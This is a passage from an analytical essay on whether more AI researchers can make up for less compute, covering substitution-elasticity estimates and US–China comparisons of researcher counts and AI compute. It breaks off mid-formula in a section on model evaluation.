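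Academics do much better if we count methods instead of models. They produced seven of Barnett's 36 innovations, including AdamW and FlashAttention. The experiments for FlashAttention took only about 430 H100-hours, on hardware equivalent to fewer than three H100s. However, the only academic innovation from 2024, a way of finishing training on high-quality data, took about 200 times as much compute. At $2 per H100-hour, that costs roughly $170,000, which a well-funded university group could afford once. But if only one idea in twenty worked and the group tested them all at that scale, each success would cost about $3.5 million.

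## Can more researchers make up for less compute?

A group short of chips can partly make up for it with more researchers, who can choose experiments more carefully, write code that wastes less chip time and learn more from small tests. How far this can go depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which nobody has measured well for AI research. The main attempt produced two estimates. One was near zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. The other was about 2.6, which would mean that researchers can replace compute fairly easily.

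### Two production functions

The simpler of the two standard formulas is the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $K$ is research compute, $L$ is the number of researchers and $A$ is overall productivity. Compute's output elasticity is $\alpha$ and labour's is $1-\alpha$, and both stay the same however lopsided the mix becomes. The constant-elasticity function, shown earlier with equal weights, is more flexible:

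$$Y = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The weight $a$ sets the relative importance of compute. As $\rho$ approaches 0, $\sigma$ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function with $\alpha = a$.

Take $a = 0.5$, start with one unit of each input, and multiply the researchers by ten while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then $\rho$ is −1 and output is

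$$Y = \left(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 10^{-1}\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.55} \approx 1.8$$

The same calculation for other values gives these multiples of the original output:

| σ | 2× researchers | 10× researchers | 1,000× researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

For any σ below 1, the ceiling is $a^{1/\rho}K$, so a laboratory with half the compute, $K$, has half the ceiling.

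The AI Futures Project estimated that China had roughly a fifth of the United States' research compute. With equal weights on compute and researchers, a country with a fifth of its rival's compute could match its rival's research output with 2.4 times as many researchers if σ is 2, or five times as many if σ is 1. If σ is 0.7, it would need more than 100,000 times as many. If σ is 0.5, no number of researchers would get it beyond 40% of its rival's output. The duplication parameter λ doesn't change these ratios, since it usually applies to the combined research effort.

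### What payrolls suggest

In Douglas and Verstyuk's Cobb-Douglas model, labour's elasticity is 0.8 and compute's is 0.2, so doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%, while doubling compute raises it by only 15%. A country with a fifth of its rival's compute would therefore need 1.5 times as many researchers to match the rival's output.

They built their compute series from official US statistics on computer investment and depreciation, assuming that a constant share of the total went to AI. Their measure of labour was the number of people in computer-science occupations. They compared these inputs with several outputs, including papers, patents, chess ratings and an index built from 8,858 combinations of machine-learning tasks and datasets.

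The 0.8 is the share of value added that American research and development organisations spent on payroll, calculated from 2017 data. Douglas and Verstyuk fixed that number before comparing the model with AI's output, and adjusted only the overall level. The model explained between 66% and 93% of the variation, depending on the measure. But series that grow steadily for decades tend to track one another anyway, so a good fit is only weak evidence that 0.8 is right.

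Growth rates don't settle the question either. Compute doubled about every two years. With an elasticity of 0.2, that alone would double output every ten years, which is about how long papers and patents took to double. Performance on machine-learning benchmarks doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing rose. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 3% to 18% of US investment in computer equipment between 2010 and 2022. If AI compute doubled every six months in that period, as the compute used in training runs did, an elasticity of 0.2 would double output every 2.5 years, but a higher elasticity and slower growth in compute would fit just as well.

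Payroll's share of spending at ordinary research organisations also seems a poor guide to companies that spend more on compute than on salaries. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, put compute's share of research spending at frontier laboratories between 0.59 and 0.75, and used 0.67. The lower figure matches reports that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. For a company that minimises its costs, compute's share of research spending is also compute's elasticity.

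With a compute elasticity of two-thirds, doubling the researchers raises output by only 26%, and the country with a fifth of the compute needs 25 times as many researchers. Across Ho and Whitfill's range of elasticities, it needs from about 10 to 125 times as many. The elasticity also determines whether compute or researchers explain most of past growth. Ho and Whitfill estimate that after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. At those rates, compute accounts for 76% of the growth in research effort with their elasticity of two-thirds, but only 28% with Douglas and Verstyuk's.

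The laboratories' own budgets are the better guide to the frontier, but an imperfect one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company doesn't minimise its costs, its spending shows only what it believes each input is worth. Spending shares also describe only the present mix of inputs. We need σ to estimate how much more valuable compute would become if a company had far less of it.

### Four laboratories and two answers

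Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily use one in place of the other, it should buy much more compute for each researcher. If it can't, the ratio should change less. For a company that minimises its costs, the constant-elasticity function gives

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

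where $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. Suppose that researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute. With σ at 0.5, compute per researcher rises 3.2-fold, so its share of the budget falls. With σ at 1 it rises tenfold and the share stays the same, and with any higher value the share goes up.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant to remove any lasting differences between companies. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error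 of 0.34, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

But this version takes no account of how large frontier models have become. If a useful experiment has to be some fixed fraction of the size of a frontier model, a given amount of compute buys fewer useful experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

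$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

The multiplier $x$ reflects how well researchers can extrapolate. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative, $x$ is 1,000. This version adds training compute to the estimating equation, and σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

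The same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, training runs become four times as large, and companies use four times as much research compute per researcher. Compute per researcher quadrupled when the relative price of labour doubled, which implies that σ is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now needs four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much. Yet companies run as many of these experiments per researcher as before, which implies that σ is 0.

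Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

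The last row deals with a problem of causation. If researchers learn to use chips better, a company may pay them more and buy them more chips, even though neither input has replaced the other. Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers to isolate changes in relative prices that AI companies probably didn't cause.

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which implies mild complementarity and a ceiling on the gains from adding researchers alone. With equal weights, that ceiling is more than 300-fold. One good reason to adjust the price of compute is that better algorithms let researchers do more with each chip. The effective price of compute has then fallen faster than rental rates suggest, so the same growth in compute per researcher implies a lower σ.

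Adding training compute to the equation changed σ drastically, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. But the data on experiments are much worse. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate that includes training compute could be badly wrong.

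They also hold $x$ constant. If researchers had improved at extrapolating as fast as training runs grew, useful experiments would have stayed the same size and the first version would be right. As a rough check, Barnett's table of innovations shows that the compute used to develop new methods grew much faster than chips became cheaper, so experiments seem to have become more expensive. This favours the version that found researchers and compute to be complements, unless inventors used more compute simply because they had it.

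### Do companies' budgets reveal what they need?

Both estimates assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute at known prices. One critic doubted this for Anthropic, guessing that doubling its researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. Yet the critic thought the company spent about 3.6 times as much on compute as on staff. If all these guesses were right, that spending ratio would be about nine times what the assumption implies. Whitfill replied with the reported figures for OpenAI. If Anthropic's budget were similar, its ratio would be about 3.5 times what the assumption implies, which is still a large gap.

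Wages may be a poor measure of what it costs to add a researcher. A company that doubles its staff every year needs experienced people to train and manage the newcomers, which can limit hiring even when the company can afford the salaries. Much of the pay also comes as shares, which have risen enormously in value, but Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is always 40% of total compensation. Compute prices have similar problems, because large buyers may get discounts and a cloud provider that invests in an AI company may not charge it the market rate. Whitfill accepted that such costs could bias σ and suggested controlling for earlier headcount as a partial remedy.

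Their method also implies that OpenAI used roughly $30 million worth of research compute in 2024, when it reportedly spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill replied that a constant error does no harm, because multiplying every figure by the same number changes only the constant in the equation. This is correct, but an error of more than thirtyfold is unlikely to have stayed constant for a decade while the companies changed so much. Whitfill agreed that this was a reason to be less certain.

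The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and they treat everyone as equally useful.

### Borrowing a number from manufacturing

Without a reliable estimate of σ for AI, some analysts use estimates from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses a σ of 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a later version of their work that gives 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States, and notes that these figures are for traditional capital, not AI.

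Epoch AI asked whether AI systems that do research could keep speeding it up without more chips, but σ matters for human researchers too. If σ is 0.7, Epoch expected the gains to fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. It acknowledged that there was no good estimate of σ for AI research itself.

Its other evidence is that compute and methods have advanced together. Among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest improvement in software, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* made a similar point and suggested that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. This is decent evidence that experiments matter, but much weaker evidence about σ, because compute would also help if it were a good substitute for researchers.

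Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, replied in 2025 that estimates borrowed from economics probably exaggerate the bottleneck. The estimates he had heard of correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100. The studies behind these estimates mostly measure short-run changes in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, yet analysts use them to predict the effect of a thousandfold change.

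σ tends to be higher over longer periods. A factory can't do much with a thousand extra workers next week, but its owners can redesign it around them over a decade. Davidson expects AI researchers to have more room to adapt than manufacturers do. They can run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment.

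Davidson also finds the implied ceilings too low to believe. With σ at 0.7, an unlimited supply of researchers, however brilliant, could make progress only five or six times as fast. But in a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that replacing median employees with people as good as the company's best would alone speed up progress sixfold. The survey was tiny and asked about a hypothetical, but it does suggest that better researchers can speed up progress in ways that more researchers can't. Davidson's best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, a thousand times as many researchers would then make research about 10 to 32 times as fast, compared with 4.5 times at Epoch AI's value.

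### A hundred million times as much compute

History provides a stronger argument against a low σ. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest, started the present AI boom. By 2025, the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold, while frontier research labour had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two inputs had equal elasticities in 2012 and σ were 0.7, compute's elasticity would since have fallen from 0.5 to roughly 0.01. Companies that minimised their costs would then spend about 1% of their research budgets on compute, but they actually spend more than half.

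Assuming equal elasticities today doesn't help. It would mean that scarce compute made extra researchers almost worthless in 2012, which is hard to believe.

Whitfill responded that compute also became much cheaper relative to wages, so companies should have bought more of it per researcher even if the two are complements. This explains why the quantity of compute grew, but not why it takes up a large share of the budget. If compute and researchers were complements, that share should have fallen as compute became cheaper.

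Davidson accepted the argument as a serious objection to models that use raw compute, but thought it weaker against models that count near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has grown by far less than eight orders of magnitude. Researchers and experiments could therefore be fairly strong complements without either having become useless.

Davidson had earlier objected that this alternative implies a slowdown in algorithmic progress that hasn't happened, since training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute and near-frontier experiments have become scarcer. However, the number of these experiments may have held steady inside the leading companies. If a company spends half as much on experiments as on a full-size model, it can run 500 tests at a thousandth of full size, whether the model costs $1 million or $100 million. The disagreement between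 Davidson and Epoch AI therefore depends largely on the same unknown as the split between Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which is how large an experiment has to be.

The evidence isn't strong enough to choose a single value of σ between researchers and raw compute, but 0.7 looks too low. Strong substitution also looks doubtful, because some methods need large experiments and small ones can give misleading results. Even if σ is 1, the laboratories' budgets imply that a country with half its rival's research compute would need four times as many equally good researchers as its rival to match its output. If σ is 0.7, it would need about 16 times as many.

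### One σ for every situation

These calculations assume that σ is the same whether compute is plentiful or scarce, which is probably wrong. Laboratories can make progress in several ways, some of which use far less compute than others. When chips are scarce, a laboratory can move people from large experiments to making code faster or reducing memory use. DeepSeek did something like this when it redesigned a model to send less data over its slow connections. Even if researchers and compute are complements within each kind of work, switching between kinds of work makes them better substitutes for the laboratory as a whole.

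These savings may run out, however, as the shortage grows. A laboratory that loses a fifth of its compute can cancel its least useful experiments and tidy up its code, but one that loses nine-tenths may have to cut experiments it needs. If so, σ would be high for a small shortage and low for a severe one, and a study of small changes would overstate how well researchers can replace compute in a severe shortage. The study could also understate how well they can do so over time, because researchers who have worked with few chips for years may have found methods that suit a small supply.

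The formula is also symmetrical, so if extra researchers face a ceiling when compute is fixed, extra compute must face one when the number of researchers is fixed. The second ceiling is less plausible, because a small team can always train a larger model or let a program search through more designs. In one alternative model, extra compute always helps, but there is a limit to how much researchers can add to it. Strangely, this model also implies that if researchers and compute grew together for long enough, further researchers would eventually contribute nothing.

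The function is also limited because it describes only a single period. If researchers find a way to run each experiment with half the compute, they can run twice as many on the same chips the next year, so a large workforce can ease its own compute shortage. This works if the experiments stay at the same level of capability. Whitfill and Wu note that better methods don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because a company that also uses those methods to train a more capable model raises the standard its experiments have to meet.

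Time can also be a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual model sets no hard limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so it implies that an enormous workforce could make years of progress in minutes. But experiments take time to finish, and some ideas depend on earlier results. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current quality of software limits how much extra effort can achieve at once, but its parameters are even harder to estimate than the usual model's.

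### How to get a better estimate

Recent formal models do not show whether more researchers can make up for less compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) both assume, rather than estimate, that research speed has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed. In both models, speed also depends on how capable existing AI is, but not on the number of human researchers.

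Direct experiments would be more informative. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called for laboratories to randomise how much labour and experiment compute teams receive. This would remove the need to guess wages and chip prices, but it would be expensive, and experiments with small teams might not reveal much about research that needs frontier-sized models. Using AI agents instead of human researchers would be cheaper, though agents may use chips differently from people.

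The cheapest study Cunningham and colleagues propose is a survey. Managers would say how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The last answer would help measure λ, but the survey would be a poor way to estimate σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could estimate their output precisely enough to distinguish the two.

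A severe shortage might be a better case to consider. If a laboratory lost 90% of its research compute but kept all its staff, its output would fall to 18% of its previous level if σ is 0.5, 32% if σ is 1, and 43% if σ is 2.

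## Where do AI researchers work, and how should they be counted?

If researchers can partly make up for scarce compute, the number in each country matters. But estimates for the United States alone range from 14,000 to more than 220,000, depending on who counts as an AI researcher. The best comparison with China covers only authors at a single conference, and it puts China ahead. It probably misses many of the people who build the strongest American models.

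### China's rise among conference authors

Ma and Yang's study for the Carnegie Endowment covers NeurIPS 2025, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of them, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news report. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of NeurIPS authors working in the United States fell from 46% to 34%, while the share working in China rose from 27% to 41%.

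Two changes contributed about equally to China's rise. The share of authors with a first degree from a Chinese university rose from 46% to 57%, and the share of those graduates who worked in China rose from 57% to 69%. Either change alone would have lifted China's share only to about 32%. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma points to the many jobs Chinese AI companies now offer and to tighter visa rules that make it harder to move to the United States.

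The number of conference authors working in the United States more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, even though their share fell. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 59% of authors at the 2019 conference worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. That conference accepted 1,428 papers with about four authors each, so at most about 3,300 of its authors worked at American institutions. In 2025, about 8,800 did. Over the same period, the Chinese group grew from about 600 to more than 10,000 and overtook the American group.

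The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports similar shares from a separate count. In a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors, 37% were in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones. Co-authors often work in the same country, so 600 papers provide much less information than 4,000 unconnected people would, and a difference of a few points from Ma and Yang's figures isn't surprising.

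Both counts have weaknesses that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Ma and Yang's data came from OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. AI coding tools helped process the data, and people checked the results. Researchers who change jobs without updating their profiles are still counted at their old jobs. If researchers in one country fill in their profiles more completely, that country's share of researchers may also look larger than it is.

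### Leading in numbers while losing people

China leads in the number of elite researchers even though far more have left than arrived. Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These numbers match, to within rounding, the number of sampled authors who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there, so they don't seem to describe movements during 2025. A researcher who left Beijing for an American graduate school in 2005 would still count as a Chinese loss.

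The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares more precisely, as 40.6% for China and 34.2% for the United States. Combined with the net figures and the retention rates, they imply roughly these numbers for the sample:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there | 5,900 | 1,370 |
| Of those, now work elsewhere | 1,830 | 150 |
| Came from elsewhere | 100 | 2,300 |
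| Work there now | 4,170 | 3,520 |

China educated more than four times as many of these researchers as the United States did, so it still has more left after losing almost a third of them. The United States keeps 89% of its graduates, but they make up only about a third of its elite workforce. By The Economist's count, about 35% of authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, and about the same share have one from the United States.

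The net figures accumulate over whole careers, so they react slowly to changes in migration. More recent movements look worse for the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which tracks a much broader group of AI authors and inventors, shows the net flow into the United States falling from about 325 people a month at its peak in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025. The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies talent outside China, so they may miss many moves between China and the United States. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China in 2019, compared with 28% in 2025.

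Which country gets credit for research can also depend on how origin and workplace are defined. 凤凰网 describes the career of He Kaiming, who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. While there, he and several colleagues wrote the paper on residual networks, whose main idea is now part of nearly every generative AI model. The paper was Chinese research by place of work but American by the employer's headquarters. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind, so in Ma and Yang's terms he is a loss for China and a gain for the United States.

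The country where someone earned their first degree is only a rough guide to where they come from. A Chinese citizen who earns a first degree in California and then takes a job there counts as an American who stayed, although the United States attracted that person from abroad.

### Who stays in the United States and who goes home

Sheehan and Zhuang started with 675 authors from a random sample of NeurIPS 2019 papers and followed the 100 who had a Chinese first degree and were studying or working at an American institution. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

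With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%, but there was clearly no mass return from this group. The result covers only people already in the American system by 2019. Younger researchers increasingly stay in China from the start, so they don't appear in a study that begins with people in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang make this point and worry more about new arrivals than about departures.

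*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 people on seven papers. Zegart and Johnston found affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had past American affiliations, and most of those 80 were now in China. Zegart and Johnston see this as a failure of retention.

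That conclusion doesn't follow, because the sample includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers. Chinese researchers who studied in the United States and stayed there would rarely appear in it. Sheehan and Zhuang's study is much better evidence about retention. The DeepSeek data do show that a company can build a strong model with staff who mostly trained in China. The Economist likewise found that none of the core contributors to R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, had a degree from outside China.

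The 53.5% may be too low. Zegart and Johnston took affiliations from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. In 2025 it listed some of the DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. These are unlikely employers for people building language models, so its records probably mix up some authors with others of the same name. This would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, and perhaps more widely cited.

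### Counting the whole workforce

Conference authors are a small part of the research workforce. Digital Science, a company that runs a large database of publications, has tried to count all active AI researchers. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives the company's July 2025 figure for China as 30,000. 凤凰网 cites more recent Digital Science figures of 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States.

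A 70% increase in little more than a year would be remarkable, so the definition or the period covered probably changed. The higher figure may include students. The Economist, using Digital Science's data, reports that students make up 47% of China's AI researchers and about 30% of those in the West. Without students, China would have about 27,000 researchers and the United States about 10,000, which would make China's lead 2.8 to 1 instead of 3.6 to 1.

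Another count puts the United States ahead. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) describes a report by the data company Dongbi and an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. They counted 52,000 AI researchers in China and more than 63,000 in the United States.

| Count | China | United States | Chinese researchers per American one |
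|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 authors (Carnegie Endowment) | 41% | 34% | 1.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors (The Economist) | 37% | 32% | 1.2 |
| Active researchers (Digital Science, via 凤凰网) | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 |
| Researchers (Dongbi, via TMTPost) | 52,000 | 63,000 | 0.8 |
| Authors and inventors (Stanford HAI) | not covered | 220,520 | – |

Digital Science and Dongbi nearly agree on the number of AI researchers in China but differ by a factor of 4.5 on the United States. A looser definition of "AI researcher" should raise both countries' figures, so their counts must differ in some way that affects the countries unevenly.

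The NeurIPS data suggest that 14,000 is too low for the United States. The roughly 8,800 authors who worked there would be 63% of the country's active AI researchers, and it is hard to believe that such a large share had a paper at one conference in one year. The same calculation for China gives a more plausible 20%. The true China-to-US ratio for the whole workforce is therefore probably well below 3.6 to 1, though these data can't show which country has more researchers.

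The largest figure, 220,520, includes people Zeki identified through datasets and models as well as research papers. Stanford HAI concludes from this data that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but Zeki doesn't cover China, the United States' main rival.

### Researchers who don't publish

All these counts rely on published work, which is their biggest weakness for measuring frontier research. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as model size and training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. A researcher who improves a training method at one of these companies may not be able to publish it. The Economist reports that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, and that China's open-model culture encourages its companies to publish. So conference data probably undercount American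 researchers and may overcount Chinese researchers relative to their contribution.

Even a fairly small undercount would matter. Ma and Yang's shares, applied to all 25,677 authors, put China ahead by about 1,650 people. It seems quite possible that American laboratories employ that many more unpublished researchers of NeurIPS quality than Chinese ones do, which would bring the two countries level. The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, although these included marketing, design and leadership staff.

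Changes in the ranking of institutions could have the same cause. Google was first in 2022 and Peking University was first in 2025, which could mean that Peking University attracted more good researchers, that Google published less, or both. These explanations imply very different things about who is ahead, and we can't tell from a list of authors how much each contributed.

Most of the Chinese researchers in these counts also work far from the frontier. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives Dongbi's counts of AI researchers by employer: 3,453 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2,667 at Tsinghua, 2,123 at Peking University, 992 at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba. The two companies together employ about 3% of the national total. Few universities have the chips for frontier-scale tests, though universities train the people whom companies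 later hire.

### A few hundred people per model

The teams behind leading models are tiny compared with any national count of AI researchers. DeepSeek-V3 had 197 listed authors. Zegart and Johnston found that 148 of them worked in research and engineering, while most of the others labelled data or handled business and compliance. R1 had 194 contributors, and DeepSeek named 18 of them as core. Only 31 people appear on all seven of the company's main papers.

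China's roughly 10,400 NeurIPS authors would be enough for 70 teams as large as the research and engineering staff of DeepSeek-V3. Many of them study subjects such as computer vision or learning theory and might not be much use on a language model. Even so, a general shortage of trained researchers is unlikely to be what holds China back. It could still be short of exceptional researchers or people with experience of very large training runs.

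Headcounts can't show such a shortage because they weight everyone equally. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which describes the approach Ma and Yang adopted, lists three main questions: where top researchers come from, where they work, and what their career paths are. These questions don't cover how much each researcher contributes.

Citations suggest that researchers' contributions are very unequal. Zegart and Johnston looked at the 265 authors listed on the report for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. These authors had a mean of 4,403 citations but a median of only 338. If citations follow a lognormal distribution, the top tenth of the group received about 84% of the total. The same calculation gives about 65% for the DeepSeek authors in the 2025 study, who had a mean of just over 1,000 and a median of 249. If contributions to frontier models are anywhere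 near this concentrated, where a few dozen people work could matter more than a seven-point gap in national shares.

However, citations are a poor measure of who improves a model. They favour older researchers and popular topics, and an engineer who keeps a huge training run from failing may have none. Success can also raise citation counts. The median citation count for DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, partly because other researchers were citing the company's new papers.

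Some evidence suggests that China's published research is about as influential as its number of researchers would predict. Stanford HAI counts 41 Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, which is close to China's share of NeurIPS authors. China does less well on patents. It received 74% of the world's AI patents in 2024, but only 30% of the citations from later patents to AI patents granted since 2010. The United States had about 12% of the patents and 52% of the citations. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since older patents have had longer to collect citations and inventors tend to cite patents from their own country. The papers are probably a better guide to AI research, but neither measure covers what companies keep secret.

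A retention rate counts every departure equally, whether the person leaving is a leading researcher or a doctoral student who goes home and never publishes again. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who left for China, two founded companies and two others took senior AI jobs at large technology firms. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models. KrASIA reports that Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, moved to Tencent. If 10% of a group leaves, the United States could therefore lose much more or much less than 10% of what the group would have achieved.

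### Many researchers on the same topics

A headcount also can't show how many different approaches people are trying. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports that, according to an index of AI research for the first quarter of 2026, researchers in mainland China concentrated most heavily on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range.

In the best-of-*n* model, slight herding can cancel a modest lead in numbers. Suppose China tries 1,190 approaches and the United States tries 1,000, in line with Ma and Yang's shares, and quality follows a normal distribution. If the American approaches were independent, a correlation of 0.03 among the Chinese ones would make the expected best result the same in both countries. However, the index measures topics, and two teams working on the same topic may try very different methods.

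## What does the comparison of the United States and China show?

China has about as many elite AI researchers as the United States, or more, but far less compute. If the number of researchers mattered most, Chinese models should lead, and if compute mattered most, American models should be far ahead. American models lead by months rather than years. But the comparison is a poor natural experiment, because the two countries also differ in money, chip supply and much else, and Chinese companies learn from American ones.

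### How much compute does China have?

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include everything:

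| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's 20 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models need, is almost the same number.

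These estimates differ mostly because they count different chips. Legal purchases plus Huawei's chips come to about 6% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's ownership figure. Adding other Chinese-made chips and smuggled ones raises the share to 9%. That is consistent with customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which suggest that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The American lead is therefore about 14 to 1 by ownership, 7 to 1 by location, and perhaps 5 to 1 if rented chips count as Chinese.

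All these figures measure peak arithmetic speed, which overstates how well some chips perform in practice. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese chips may not perform as well as their specifications suggest, and that Nvidia won't service smuggled Nvidia chips. It also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of communication delays. I find this unconvincing, since chips in a training run communicate mostly with one another rather than with engineers in China.

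The gap will probably widen unless China imports or rents much more compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much as the United States, according to testimony published by the Hudson Institute.

### Two months behind, or nine?

The measured gap between Chinese and American models can depend on who picks the tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

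CAISI combines many benchmarks by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

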